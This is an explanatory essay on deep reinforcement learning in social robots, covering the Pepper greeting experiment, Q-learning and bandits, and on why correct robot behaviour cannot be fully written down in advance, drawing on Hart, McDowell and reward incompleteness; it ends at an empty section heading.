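# Deep reinforcement learning in social robots, and how far correct behaviour can be fixed in advance

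## What is a social robot, and how does it learn from feedback?

A social robot is a robot with a physical body that interacts and communicates with people, and that people expect to follow their norms. Designers build these robots for schools, shops, hospitals, care homes and reception desks. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reviews existing definitions and finds that two features stand out, a body and an ability to communicate. The survey therefore leaves out on-screen characters, which have no body, and industrial robots. It quotes a definition by Bartneck and Forlizzi in which the norms are set by the people the robot meets and not by its maker, so a robot can work exactly as its engineers built it and still behave badly.

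Pepper, a humanoid made by Aldebaran, has a camera in its forehead and a depth sensor behind its eyes. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) put a Pepper in a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms to greet people who came by. Akalin and Loutfi describe an experiment in which people taught Nao, another humanoid, to sort objects while they watched it through a webcam and scored its actions on a screen. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed Sota, a 28 cm tall robot that looks like a child, beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall. It gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters over 12 days.

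When Qureshi and colleagues were writing, most social robots either ran a fixed program or had a human operator controlling them. Their Pepper robot instead adjusted its behaviour based on what happened after it acted.

### A score instead of the right answer

In supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. To teach a robot to greet people this way, someone would have to label thousands of camera frames with what the robot should do, such as wave, wait or leave the person alone. The program would then extend the pattern to new frames. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for interactive tasks it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of the situations the learner will face.

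In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback, in contrast to the instructive feedback of supervised learning, which provides the correct answer. Evaluative feedback gives the robot much less information. If Pepper holds out its hand and nobody takes it, Pepper can't tell from the low reward whether a wave would have gone better or whether every action would have failed. The reward can also come late. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) notes that thousands of time steps can lie between an action and the reward it leads to.

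The standard formalism divides time into steps. At step t the robot is in a state Sₜ, which in practice means the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and is in a new state. The policy, a mapping from states to actions, determines what the robot does. For the greeting robot, the state consists of the last eight images from the camera and the last eight from the depth sensor. The actions are waiting, looking towards a person, waving and offering a handshake. The reward is 1 if a touch sensor on the hand registers a handshake, −0.1 if the robot offers one and the sensor registers nothing, and 0 for the other three actions.

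Learning aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁ (summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …)

The designer chooses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Pepper looks at someone, waves, and then gets a handshake, so that the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the return counted from the first look is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. With γ at 0, the return is 0, and looking and waving could never acquire any value because neither earns a reward of its own. Qureshi and colleagues used 0.99. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conversational Robots Playing Games*, Cuayáhuitl trained a Pepper to play noughts and crosses with γ at 0.7, which would make the return in the handshake example 0.49.

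### One step of Q-learning

The robot cannot observe a return in advance, so it has to estimate one. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the return the robot will collect if it takes that action now and the best available actions from then on. After every step the method corrects the number a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

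Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, a new estimate that includes one real reward. The whole bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate.

Suppose a robot facing someone in a corridor estimates the value of offering a handshake at 0.2. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best value in the next state is 0.3. The robot offers its hand, but the person walks on, which gives a reward of −0.1. The target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.17, which is 0.03 below the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot lowers its estimate by half that gap, to 0.185. If the person had shaken hands, the reward would have been 1, the target 1 + 0.27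 = 1.27, and the gap 1.07, so the estimate would have risen to 0.735.

The two outcomes move the estimate by very different amounts, because the reward for a success is ten times the size of the penalty for a refusal. If the other numbers stay the same, it takes five refusals in a row to bring the estimate from 0.735 back below 0.2. In this example, refusals alone can never push the estimate below 0.17, because each update also includes the reward expected from the next state.

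Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the true optimal values. The proof requires that the robot keeps updating its estimate for every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. It also assumes that the robot can store a separate estimate for each pair of state and action.

### What the deep network adds

A table cannot handle camera images, because it would need a row for every possible combination of brightness values. The greeting robot's greyscale input is eight images of 198 by 198 pixels, or 313,632 values, and its depth input is just as large. No combination would ever come up twice, and what the robot learned in one row would not help it in any other.

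Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network of many layers, which computes the estimates from the raw image using a large set of adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of the gap in the Q-learning bracket. Since all images share the weights, a correction after one handshake also changes the estimates for similar images. Programmers don't have to specify features such as faces or outstretched hands in advance, because the layers learn to detect whatever patterns help predict the return.

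Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built the first network of this kind, the deep Q-network, for Atari video games. They gave it only the screen pixels, the score and the list of possible moves. They tested the same design on seven games, and it beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. The network has one output per action, so a single pass gives the values of all the actions. Qureshi and colleagues kept this arrangement, with four outputs, and used one stream of layers for greyscale images and another for depth images.

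Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks were often unstable, for reasons that apply to robots as much as to games. Pepper's camera delivers ten frames a second, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. The robot's behaviour also determines what data it collects, so while it favours waving, it mostly collects experience of waving. Experience replay addresses both problems by storing each experience and training on a random sample from the store. A target network, an older copy of the weights that is updated only occasionally, supplies the "best next value" in the formula, so the target does not shift with every correction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits these two techniques with stabilising the 2015 version of the deep Q-network, which learned 49 games.

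However, the convergence proof for tables does not apply to the network. Because the network uses the same weights in every situation, an experience in the cafeteria can change what the robot does at the reception desk, for better or worse, even if nobody intended it.

Deep reinforcement learning has worked well in robots outside social robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) attributes the most notable real-world successes of reinforcement learning in robots to deep methods, with most of those successes coming in the preceding five years. There is less evidence from social robots. Plain Q-learning and its variants were the most common choice in the studies that Akalin and Loutfi collected in 2021, and only a handful used deep networks. Research on navigation among people has since grown enough to have its own survey, *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025).

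### Why the robot has to try things

A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would soon stop learning. If the first few people refused its handshake, the estimate for handshakes would drop below the others and the robot would never offer one again, even if later visitors would have welcomed it. Sutton and Barto measured this effect on 2,000 artificial problems, each with ten options and 1,000 choices. The method that always took the option with the highest estimate found the best one in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of the best option had given low rewards, and it never tried that option again.

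Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the robot picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. In Sutton and Barto's test with ε at 0.1, the method usually found the best action but could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because it kept picking actions at random even after there was nothing left to learn. Designers often lower ε as training proceeds. Mnih and colleagues started at 1, where every action is random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames.

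When a robot learns among people, its behaviour during training matters too. A random move in a video game only loses points, but a robot exploring at random may try to shake hands with someone carrying a tray. Sutton and Barto show how Q-learning handles this kind of risk with a walk along a cliff, where each step loses 1 point and a fall loses 100. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge, but sometimes falls off because it is still exploring. Its estimates leave out the danger of these random moves because they assume that the best action will follow. A related method called Sarsa learns from the actions the program actually takes, including random ones. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

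### When a bandit is enough

Some tasks need only a simpler method called a bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A bandit chooses repeatedly among a few options and estimates the average reward for each. It does not model how a choice affects later states, so it has no discounted future reward to estimate. Contextual bandits also take in a description of the present situation, but an action still affects only the reward that immediately follows.

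Song and colleagues used a bandit to choose how the robot Sota talked. It had six options, which combined three speeds (slow, normal and fast) with two lengths of answer (concise and detailed). The bandit picked one at the start of each encounter and received a success or failure signal at the end. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family generated the words, so the bandit learned only which speed and length to use.

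The robot chose between options using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The method keeps two counts for each option, one that goes up with each success and one that goes up with each failure. These counts define a probability curve over the option's true success rate. If both counts start at 1, a common choice, then four successes and one failure give counts of 5 and 2 and a curve with a mean of about 0.71. Before each encounter, the program draws one random number from every option's curve and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide curve, so it sometimes gets the highest draw by chance and is tried again. The curves narrow as evidence builds up, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

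The bandit suits Sota because how fast the robot speaks to one visitor has little effect on who walks up next. In greeting, by contrast, a wave can bring a person closer and make a handshake possible a few seconds later, and only a method that carries value back from later states can give the wave credit for that. The simpler problem needs much less experience. Song and colleagues ran 480 encounters for each kind of reward they tested, whereas Cuayáhuitl's Pepper used about 17,000 simulated dialogues to learn noughts and crosses on a three-by-three grid. The dialogues were simulated because no group of human players could have supplied so many.

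### What the designer still chooses

In all of these systems, people make many of the decisions before any learning starts. They choose the sensors, which determine what can influence the robot. Pepper's reward came from a touch sensor hidden under a woollen glove, so a friendly nod from someone with full hands counted as a failed handshake. People also choose the actions. Pepper could not learn to bow, because bowing was not one of its actions, and Song and colleagues tried out all six of Sota's speaking styles beforehand and agreed that they were natural and safe. Cuayáhuitl remarks that learning robots tend to have small sets of actions and a single task. The robot learns which of the listed actions to take in response to which sensor readings.

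The designer also chooses the reward. Sutton and Barto advise using it to express what the robot should achieve, not how to achieve it. In practice, people revise the reward when they dislike the resulting behaviour. Cuayáhuitl's Pepper learned to play well but kept repeating phrases such as "I am Pepper". The repetition stopped after Cuayáhuitl raised the penalty for a repeated action from 1 point to 5.

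Reward values like these can determine how readily a robot offers a handshake. Suppose the robot can expect the same later reward whether it offers its hand or waits. With a reward of 1 for success and −0.1 for refusal, offering earns a positive immediate reward on average if more than one person in eleven accepts. With a penalty of −1, more than half would have to accept. The learning procedure works equally well with either penalty.

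## Why can designers not write down correct behaviour in advance?

Before a social robot meets anyone, its designers can fix three things. They can write action rules for each kind of situation, for example "if someone within two metres looks at you, wave". They can choose a reward, such as the point Pepper earned for a handshake. They can also set limits that the robot must never violate, whatever it has learned, such as a top speed. Each of these is a specification, a definition of correct behaviour written before the robot acts.

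Each kind requires the designer to know something different. To write complete action rules, the designer must know what the robot should do in every situation it will meet. To write a reward, the designer only needs a way to tell good results from bad ones afterwards. A limit only forbids some wrong actions, so the designer doesn't need to know the right one. For example, a top speed of half a metre per second applies in a cafeteria and at a funeral, even if the designer thought of neither. An argument that designers can't write complete action rules may therefore not apply to rewards or limits.

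The usual argument in social robotics is that nobody can write complete action rules. Qureshi and colleagues wrote that programming a robot to respond to people is notoriously difficult because nobody can envision every way an encounter might go. A year later, in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) called a hand-crafted policy "nearly impossible" because invisible intentions and social norms drive what people do. They suggested that robots which learn by interacting with people may be the only practical alternative. The evidence that nobody can write complete action rules is much better than the evidence that learning from interaction is the only alternative.

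### Counting situations

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe everything that matters about a scene, such as whether the person is facing the robot, carrying something, talking or in a hurry. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible scenes. If the right action also depends on the two previous scenes, there are (2²⁰)³ = 2⁶⁰ possible three-scene histories, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A designer who wrote one rule per second would need 12 days to cover the single scenes and about 37 billion years to cover the histories.

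The large number of possible scenes does not by itself prove that designers cannot write down correct behaviour in advance, because nobody writes rules one scene at a time. A rule that mentions a single fact, such as "if the person is asleep, wait", covers half of all the scenes. A rule with three conditions covers an eighth of them, or 131,072. The instruction "add 2" covers infinitely many numbers. For the argument to work, it would also have to be true that the cases where a short rule gives the wrong answer cannot be covered by a few more short rules.

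This premise is plausible for greetings. The rule "offer a handshake to anyone who stops and faces you" fails when the person is photographing the robot, which is Qureshi and colleagues' example of a failed handshake. It also fails when the person has an arm in a sling, shook hands a minute ago, or is only reading the menu on the wall behind the robot. Some exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a person with full hands may put a bag down to say hello. The short rule "offer a handshake only when it is welcome" would cover all these cases, but no camera records whether a handshake is welcome. A rule that used only what the robot can observe would be very long.

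This argument is not a proof, and probably cannot be. Rolf and Crook concede in *What if* that no example could show that a rule was impossible to write beforehand, because whoever thinks of the example could have written a rule for it. They instead offer a plausible case, in which the owner of a household robot sends it to fetch cash from a bank machine. At home the robot is allowed to take any object the owner wants, so its designers may never have given it a concept of possession. Without that concept, the robot might take the money from somebody else if the bank machine doesn't pay out.

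Rolf and Crook add that a set of rules becomes harder to keep consistent as it grows. Arithmetic supports this claim, since 100 rules contain 4,950 pairs that might conflict and 1,000 rules contain 499,500.

Correct behaviour can have a finite description. With a million scenes and four possible actions, a complete table needs two bits per scene, or about 250 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs. A trained neural network is also a finite list of numbers. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which action to enter for each scene.

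### What the designer does not know

Designers cannot know in advance everything that correct behaviour depends on, including what people intend. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) drove a robotic rubbish bin on wheels around a university café for five days. A researcher who looked like a student with a laptop sat in a corner and steered it with a joystick. The bin made 106 approaches; 42 ended with someone throwing something away and 64 with the robot leaving. The operator could not predict the outcome from what was on the table, because whether a half-eaten sandwich is rubbish depends on its owner. The operator had to go by people's glances and posture, and by whether they pointedly carried on talking.

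Hidden intentions are a problem for every policy, though, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. Suppose that 60% of the people who glance at the bin have rubbish and the rest are only curious. A policy that sees only the glance and always approaches will be wrong four times in ten. More evidence helps, so when the signs were unclear in the café, the sensible move was to keep probing by edging closer and watching what the person did next. An engineer can write that into a rule as well.

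Norms vary between places, and even between people doing the same job. Bu and colleagues found that when it was unclear whether someone had noticed the bin, some experienced operators held back and others kept going until there was no space left. Still, two experts who labelled the recordings largely agreed on when the robot had seen enough to decide (a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Rolf and Crook point to a larger problem, which is that rules written beforehand may reflect the designers' own preferences, while the robot may work among people with quite different expectations.

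Users' habits also change. Akalin and Loutfi grant that rules have the advantage of being deterministic, but they consider hand-coding laborious when users' needs and preferences keep shifting. This is a reason to update a robot after it starts work, but a weaker reason to choose any particular method of updating it. An engineer could revise the rules every month, and a learned policy goes out of date just as fast as fixed rules once learning stops.

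Designers have the most trouble predicting how people will react to the robot. Qureshi and colleagues note that a robot's actions may change a person's intention. Someone who was about to walk past may stop because Pepper waved. In the café, people who had dismissed the bin with a look gave it another, clearer look if it kept coming. So what people want at one moment depends partly on what the robot did a moment earlier, and recordings of people interacting with each other don't show this effect.

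### Older arguments against complete codes

Philosophers and lawyers met the same difficulty long before roboticists did. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can state what a kind person knows. He rejects the view that such a person deduces what to do from general principles and the facts of a situation. A kind person doesn't always spare people's feelings, for example, because sometimes another person's rights matter more. However subtle the rules, McDowell writes, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong, even to someone whose views had not changed.

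According to McDowell, ranking the concerns in advance would not help either, because no ranking holds in every situation. Someone who skips a party to comfort a friend has seen the friend's trouble as the fact that matters in that situation. McDowell calls this a perception of salience and thinks moral education mainly trains this kind of perception.

McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that without a rule there is no fact about what is correct. A pupil learns to "add 2", gets every number right up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is the same procedure as before. The pupil's answers up to 1000 are consistent with both 1002 and 1004 as the next number. So even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that sense is not a further rule.

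This reply removes an objection, but it does not show that morality cannot be fully codified. McDowell supports that claim mostly by appealing to how implausible a complete code looks to an unprejudiced eye. His conclusion also depends on a demanding idea of virtue, in which true kindness never leads to a wrong act. If kindness only supplies one reason among several, a designer might be able to list the reasons, but would still have to decide how to weigh them. There may also be acts that no kind person would ever perform, so some fixed limits may be possible. And a reception robot needs acceptable manners, not virtue, so a code that causes a minor embarrassment once a week may be good enough.

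In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offers an argument that fits robots more closely. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Hart's picture as a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. Hart calls this feature of rules open texture.

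Hart traces open texture to two handicaps. Lawmakers do not know all the combinations of circumstances that will arise, and, partly for that reason, their aims are indeterminate. The people who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but they had not considered whether quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in a toy car.

The second handicap matters a great deal for designers. Suppose the café robot reaches a table where one person beckons it over and the other is in tears. With better foresight, the designer would know this can happen, but someone would still have to decide whether service or privacy should come first. Hart also allows that rules could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and people knew every way they could combine. The world of twenty yes-or-no facts meets both conditions. Real cafés are harder because facts outside those twenty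 turn up.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, held a more radical view. According to Schauer, Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never settle any case by itself. The argument about robots doesn't depend on such a strong claim. Many greetings are ordinary, and simple rules handle them well.

Hart's chapter also explains why some rules work. A rule against killing works because hardly anything outweighs a death, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Limits on robots are reliable when they resemble this rule, as "never strike a person" does. "Never touch a person" is less reliable because it would forbid handshakes.

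Hart argues that examples, like rules, have an open texture. When a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, the son has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. He can do this because he already knows a lot about churches and fathers. McDowell similarly argues that pupils can extend a few examples to new cases because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A robot that copies people starts without that background, so giving it examples instead of rules still does not fully specify correct behaviour.

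Replacing rules with a reward does not let designers specify correct behaviour in advance either, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start from the economic idea of a complete contingent contract, which sets out what an agent will receive for every action in every state of the world. People almost never manage to write one, because they cannot think of every contingency, working out the terms takes time and money, and courts could not verify some conditions. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may seem complete, but it does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers cannot write a complete reward for similar reasons, including failures of foresight, the cost of engineering and goals that no known method can learn. They conclude that gaps in the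 reward are routine and largely unavoidable.

One example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because the contract has implied terms that come from law, custom and the prospect of blame.

Adding a penalty for broken vases would not solve the general problem. If the boxes hold equipment for injured patients and time is short, the vase should not matter. If the patients believe that breaking this vase will anger the gods, it does matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that a robot needs some way to consult the norms around it. They think building a community's norms into the machine is no more feasible than writing the complete contract.

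A reward saves the designer some work because the robot can discover ways to earn it that nobody foresaw. For example, if waving and then pausing brings more handshakes, the robot can learn to do that. But the reward does not account for goals the designer failed to anticipate, such as the comfort of a visitor who shakes hands only out of politeness.

### Other ways to give a robot its behaviour

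Even if designers cannot write complete action rules, they have at least five options besides making the robot learn by reward.

Scripts remain useful for narrow jobs. A museum guide that gives the same talk at each exhibit needs few rules, and everyone can see them. Some more advanced systems also contain scripted rules. The automatic controller that Bu and colleagues later built for their bin has one that calls for a closer look whenever the robot comes within 1.2 metres of someone who has not glanced at it.

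In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, so designers do not have to predict the situations it will meet. When something the designers did not anticipate comes up, the operator sees it and decides what to do on the spot. The designers must provide an attentive operator for as long as the robot works, and cameras and microphones good enough for the operator to follow what is going on.

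Imitation uses human behaviour as training data. Qureshi and colleagues objected in 2017 that the available systems allowed for only one partner at a time and recorded pairs of people wearing motion-tracking markers, which made them behave unnaturally. Those objections are weaker now. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey, lists four sources of demonstrations, namely existing robot policies, teleoperation, motion capture and videos of people. Human recordings are plentiful, but human bodies differ from robot bodies. *RHINO* (2025) uses recordings of people with each other and with objects to teach a humanoid interactive motions, and teleoperation to teach it to handle objects.

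*Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (2025) avoids the mismatch between human and robot bodies by recording an operator who controls the robot while it interacts with a person. The people in these recordings are reacting to the robot, so the data includes the robot's own influence on them. But the robot also learns the operator's habits, so someone has to choose whose habits are worth copying. The recordings also give little guidance for situations that the operator's choices never led to.

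Planning with a model of people deals directly with hidden intentions. The standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot keeps a probability for each possible intention, updates it after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected result. Suppose the café robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that a customer wants it to come over. Customers who want it glance at it with probability 0.8 in any two-second period, and the others with probability 0.4. After one glance, Bayes' rule gives

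0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

A second glance raises the probability to 0.63, assuming that the glances are independent given the customer's intention and that this intention does not change. If a welcome approach earns 1 point and an unwelcome one loses 1, approaching gains points on average when the probability is above 0.5, so the robot goes over after the second glance. If an unwelcome approach loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the robot waits for a third glance, which raises the probability to 0.77.

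The robot in this example does not learn by trial and error, but the designer had to supply the list of intentions, all the probabilities and the penalty for a mistake. The penalty plays the same part as a reward and can be just as incomplete. The probabilities are hard to obtain because people differ, change and react to the robot.

### What pretrained models add

Pretrained models have changed more since 2018 than any other option. These are large networks trained on text, or on text and images, before anyone connects them to a robot. Janssens and Belpaeme (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots*, write that language models have let social robots hold almost unconstrained conversations without an operator, though the robots still lack fundamental social skills. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are an attempt to supply some of these skills.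 *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026) examines how adding vision to a Pepper robot with a Mistral AI model affects the conversation and whether it slows the robot's replies.

Bu and colleagues tested whether such a model could take over from the operator of their bin. They trained a small detector on labelled clips from the café to pick out moments when someone glanced at the robot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then described the person's behaviour five separate times from a few seconds of video and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or probe further. The researchers tried two ways of combining the descriptions, and an expert judged 73% and 74% of the resulting actions right on 108 clips with a glance. Only 60% of the descriptions were accurate, so the model often chose acceptably despite getting details wrong.

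Nobody trained the vision-language model on the café, and the robot received no reward. This is direct evidence against the view that learning from its own interactions is the only practical way for a robot to handle people. The evidence is limited, though, because the expert who judged the actions had helped to label the recordings, and the system ran on replays. The people in the videos were reacting to the human operator, so the test could not show how they would have responded to the model's choices.

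A pretrained model can answer questions about a norm correctly and still fail to follow it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models with direct questions about norms. GPT-4o answered 98.75% correctly from text and 92.5% from images. The models did worse on complex norms, such as those about how to treat people who break norms.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes, where each goal could be reached either politely or rudely. For example, a robot might have to cross a road that has a crosswalk, or fetch an object that belongs to somebody else. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions spelled out the norm, compliance rose to 63.8%.

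Further tests showed that Gemini 3 Pro was mainly missing the relevant details of the scene. Without help, it followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes, and giving it five general norms retrieved from a bank of 150,000 entries raised this to only 24.5%. When the researchers described the relevant objects and people in words, without mentioning any norm, compliance rose to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached when they stated the exact rule.

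This result fits McDowell's account surprisingly well, because the model improved far more when the salient facts were pointed out than when it was given extra rules. Zhao and colleagues did not check separately whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, which weakens the comparison. The scenes were also synthetic and short, and the scores are for models available in mid-2026. Even so, the results make it doubtful that these systems mainly need a larger list of norms.

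Every approach leaves the designers with something to provide before the robot starts work.

| Approach | Where the behaviour comes from | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Rules written by engineers | Every trigger and every response |
| Teleoperation | A person's judgement at the time | An operator for each working hour, and a good view of the scene |
| Imitation | Recordings of people or operators | Demonstrations, a choice of whom to copy, and a way to fit human movements to the robot |
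| Planning with a model of people | Calculation from probabilities | Possible intentions, their probabilities, and the cost of mistakes |
| Pretrained model | Patterns in text and images | A list of actions, prompts, and a way to draw attention to what matters |
| Reinforcement learning | The robot's own trials | A list of actions, a reward, and many encounters in which mistakes are tolerable |

### How much of the case is for reinforcement learning?

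Most of the reasons against complete action rules support learning, but not learning from reward in particular. If short rules cannot cover the exceptions, a robot needs a way to apply what worked in familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. A network trained on demonstrations can do this, and so can one trained on text and video. Akalin and Loutfi observe that people sometimes cannot explain why they behave as they do. That counts against rules, but people who can't explain a greeting can usually demonstrate one. When people's intentions are hidden, a robot needs to gather evidence, which planning handles more explicitly than the other methods. When habits change, the robot needs updates, and new demonstrations or a revised prompt can provide those too.

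The best argument for reinforcement learning is that robots influence the people around them. A film of two friends meeting does not show how strangers react to a rubbish bin that rolls up to their table. An operator's recordings show some reactions, but only to the actions the operator chose. A robot that learns by reward can try other actions, observe the reactions and keep what works.

Akalin and Loutfi warn, however, that learning through live interaction takes so long that users get tired and hardware wears out. Simulation would be faster, but it requires a model that predicts how people behave, which is much the same model that planners need and designers find so hard to write. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, argues that the people robots meet cannot be simulated, even though the robots can, and that social robotics should move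 beyond designed behaviour and imitation and let robots learn during long deployments among people. Most of the paper is about designing a reward from facial expressions and tone of voice, so even a committed advocate of reinforcement learning has to begin with a specification.

In 2018, Qureshi and colleagues suggested that learning through interaction might be the only practical approach. The alternatives they discussed were hand-written policies, intention models based on body movements, and recordings of two people. Their claim was reasonable then but is too strong now. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage where a sensor can register success, failed attempts do little harm, and the robot meets many people. It can also be combined with other methods, as in the shopping mall, where Sota used a bandit with a pretrained language model.

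## What did a robot learn from greeting strangers for fourteen days?

Greeting strangers in a busy cafeteria is a task well suited to reinforcement learning. Qureshi and colleagues, then at Osaka University, tried it with a Pepper robot and first presented the experiment at a conference in 2016. They knew of no earlier work that used deep reinforcement learning for physical interaction between a robot and people, and Akalin and Loutfi count their study among the pioneering ones.

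Engineers had programmed each of Pepper's four actions in full. When it waited, Pepper turned its head at random. When it looked, it turned towards any sound or movement and, if it found a person there, followed the person with its head. When it waved, it said "hello" and tracked the person in the same way. To shake hands, it held out its right arm for a few seconds, and if the touch sensor registered contact, it closed its hand and said "Nice to meet you". Pepper therefore only had to learn when to use each action, not how to perform it.

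### Four hours a day in public

People, unlike an Atari game, don't pause between moves while a deep Q-network updates its weights, so the researchers separated acting from learning. Each day Pepper interacted with people for about four hours with fixed weights and stored every experience, meaning the images, the action, the reward and the images that followed. Then it went to its resting position while a desktop computer trained the network. The program drew 2,000 stored experiences at random, worked through them in batches of 25, updating the weights after each batch, and did this ten times. Pepper started the next day with the weights produced by these 800 updates.

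The network ran on a separate computer, so Pepper's pace depended on the wireless connection. With a fast connection, it completed 2,010 steps in four hours, about one every seven seconds. At that pace, 14 four-hour days would have produced about 28,000 steps. Pepper collected 13,938, just under 1,000 a day. The number of steps is not the number of people it met, because one visitor could account for several steps and steps in an empty room also counted.

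The shortfall left Pepper far more random than planned. The exploration rate ε, the probability of a random action, was supposed to fall in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 over 28,000 steps. If it followed the steps Pepper actually took, its final value was

1 − 0.9 × 13,938 / 28,000 ≈ 0.55

On the last day, Pepper still picked more than half of its actions at random. A random pick matches the network's highest-rated action one time in four, so Pepper took that action only about 59% of the time. Over the fortnight, ε averaged 0.78, so nearly 11,000 of the 13,938 actions were random.

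The random actions didn't spoil the training. Q-learning can learn from actions that its own policy would not have chosen, and random behaviour produces refused handshakes as well as accepted ones. But the people who met Pepper during those 14 days mostly met a robot acting at random, so the finished policy had to be tested separately.

### What the judges approved

The greyscale and depth streams of Pepper's network have identical layers but train separately, and each makes its own estimates for the four actions. The program combines them only when Pepper has to act. It puts both sets of estimates on a common scale, averages them, and picks the action with the highest result. When a visitor was photographing the robot, for example, Pepper looked, because looking scored 0.28, compared with 0.26 for waiting, 0.24 for a handshake and 0.21 for waving.

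To test the trained network, Qureshi and colleagues collected another 4,480 greyscale and depth frames, enough for 560 scenes of eight frames each. Three volunteers watched each scene, saw which action the robot had chosen, and said whether it was right. If most of them thought it was wrong, the three agreed on a better one. The published accuracy is 95.3% for the full network, 85.9% for the greyscale stream alone and 82.6% for depth alone.

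These accuracy percentages seem to treat each scene as four yes-or-no questions, one per action, since the other published error rates fit that count. If the robot waited when it should have waved, it got "wave" and "wait" wrong but "look" and "handshake" right. A wrong choice therefore still scores 50%, and a robot that chose at random would score about 62.5%. The true positive rate is more informative because, on this count, it equals the share of scenes in which the volunteers accepted the robot's choice. It was 90.7% (508 of 560 scenes) with the streams combined, compared with 71.8% and 66.2% for the single streams, so combining them helped much more than the accuracy figures suggest.

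The choices the volunteers approved look sensible. Pepper waited when the room was empty, when someone was working on a laptop or carrying things, and when a group was walking away. It waved at a person coming down the stairs. In one sequence, two people appeared, and Pepper looked at them, waved, and then got a handshake.

The researchers conclude that the network had learned to recognise activities, walking directions and the way people were facing, all of which help to infer intentions. The examples support a weaker conclusion, because someone working on a laptop may also be seated, still and some distance away, and any of these could have lowered the estimated value of a handshake. To find out which cue mattered, an experimenter would have to change one at a time, for instance by filming the same person in the same spot with and without a bag.

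The judging procedure probably favoured the robot too. The volunteers judged the robot's choice instead of naming their own because several actions can be acceptable in one scene. But people who have just seen an answer may accept it as long as it is defensible. The researchers could have avoided this by asking the volunteers to rate all four actions without knowing which one the robot had picked. There were also only three volunteers, and a majority vote doesn't show how often they disagreed.

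### Why people stopped shaking hands

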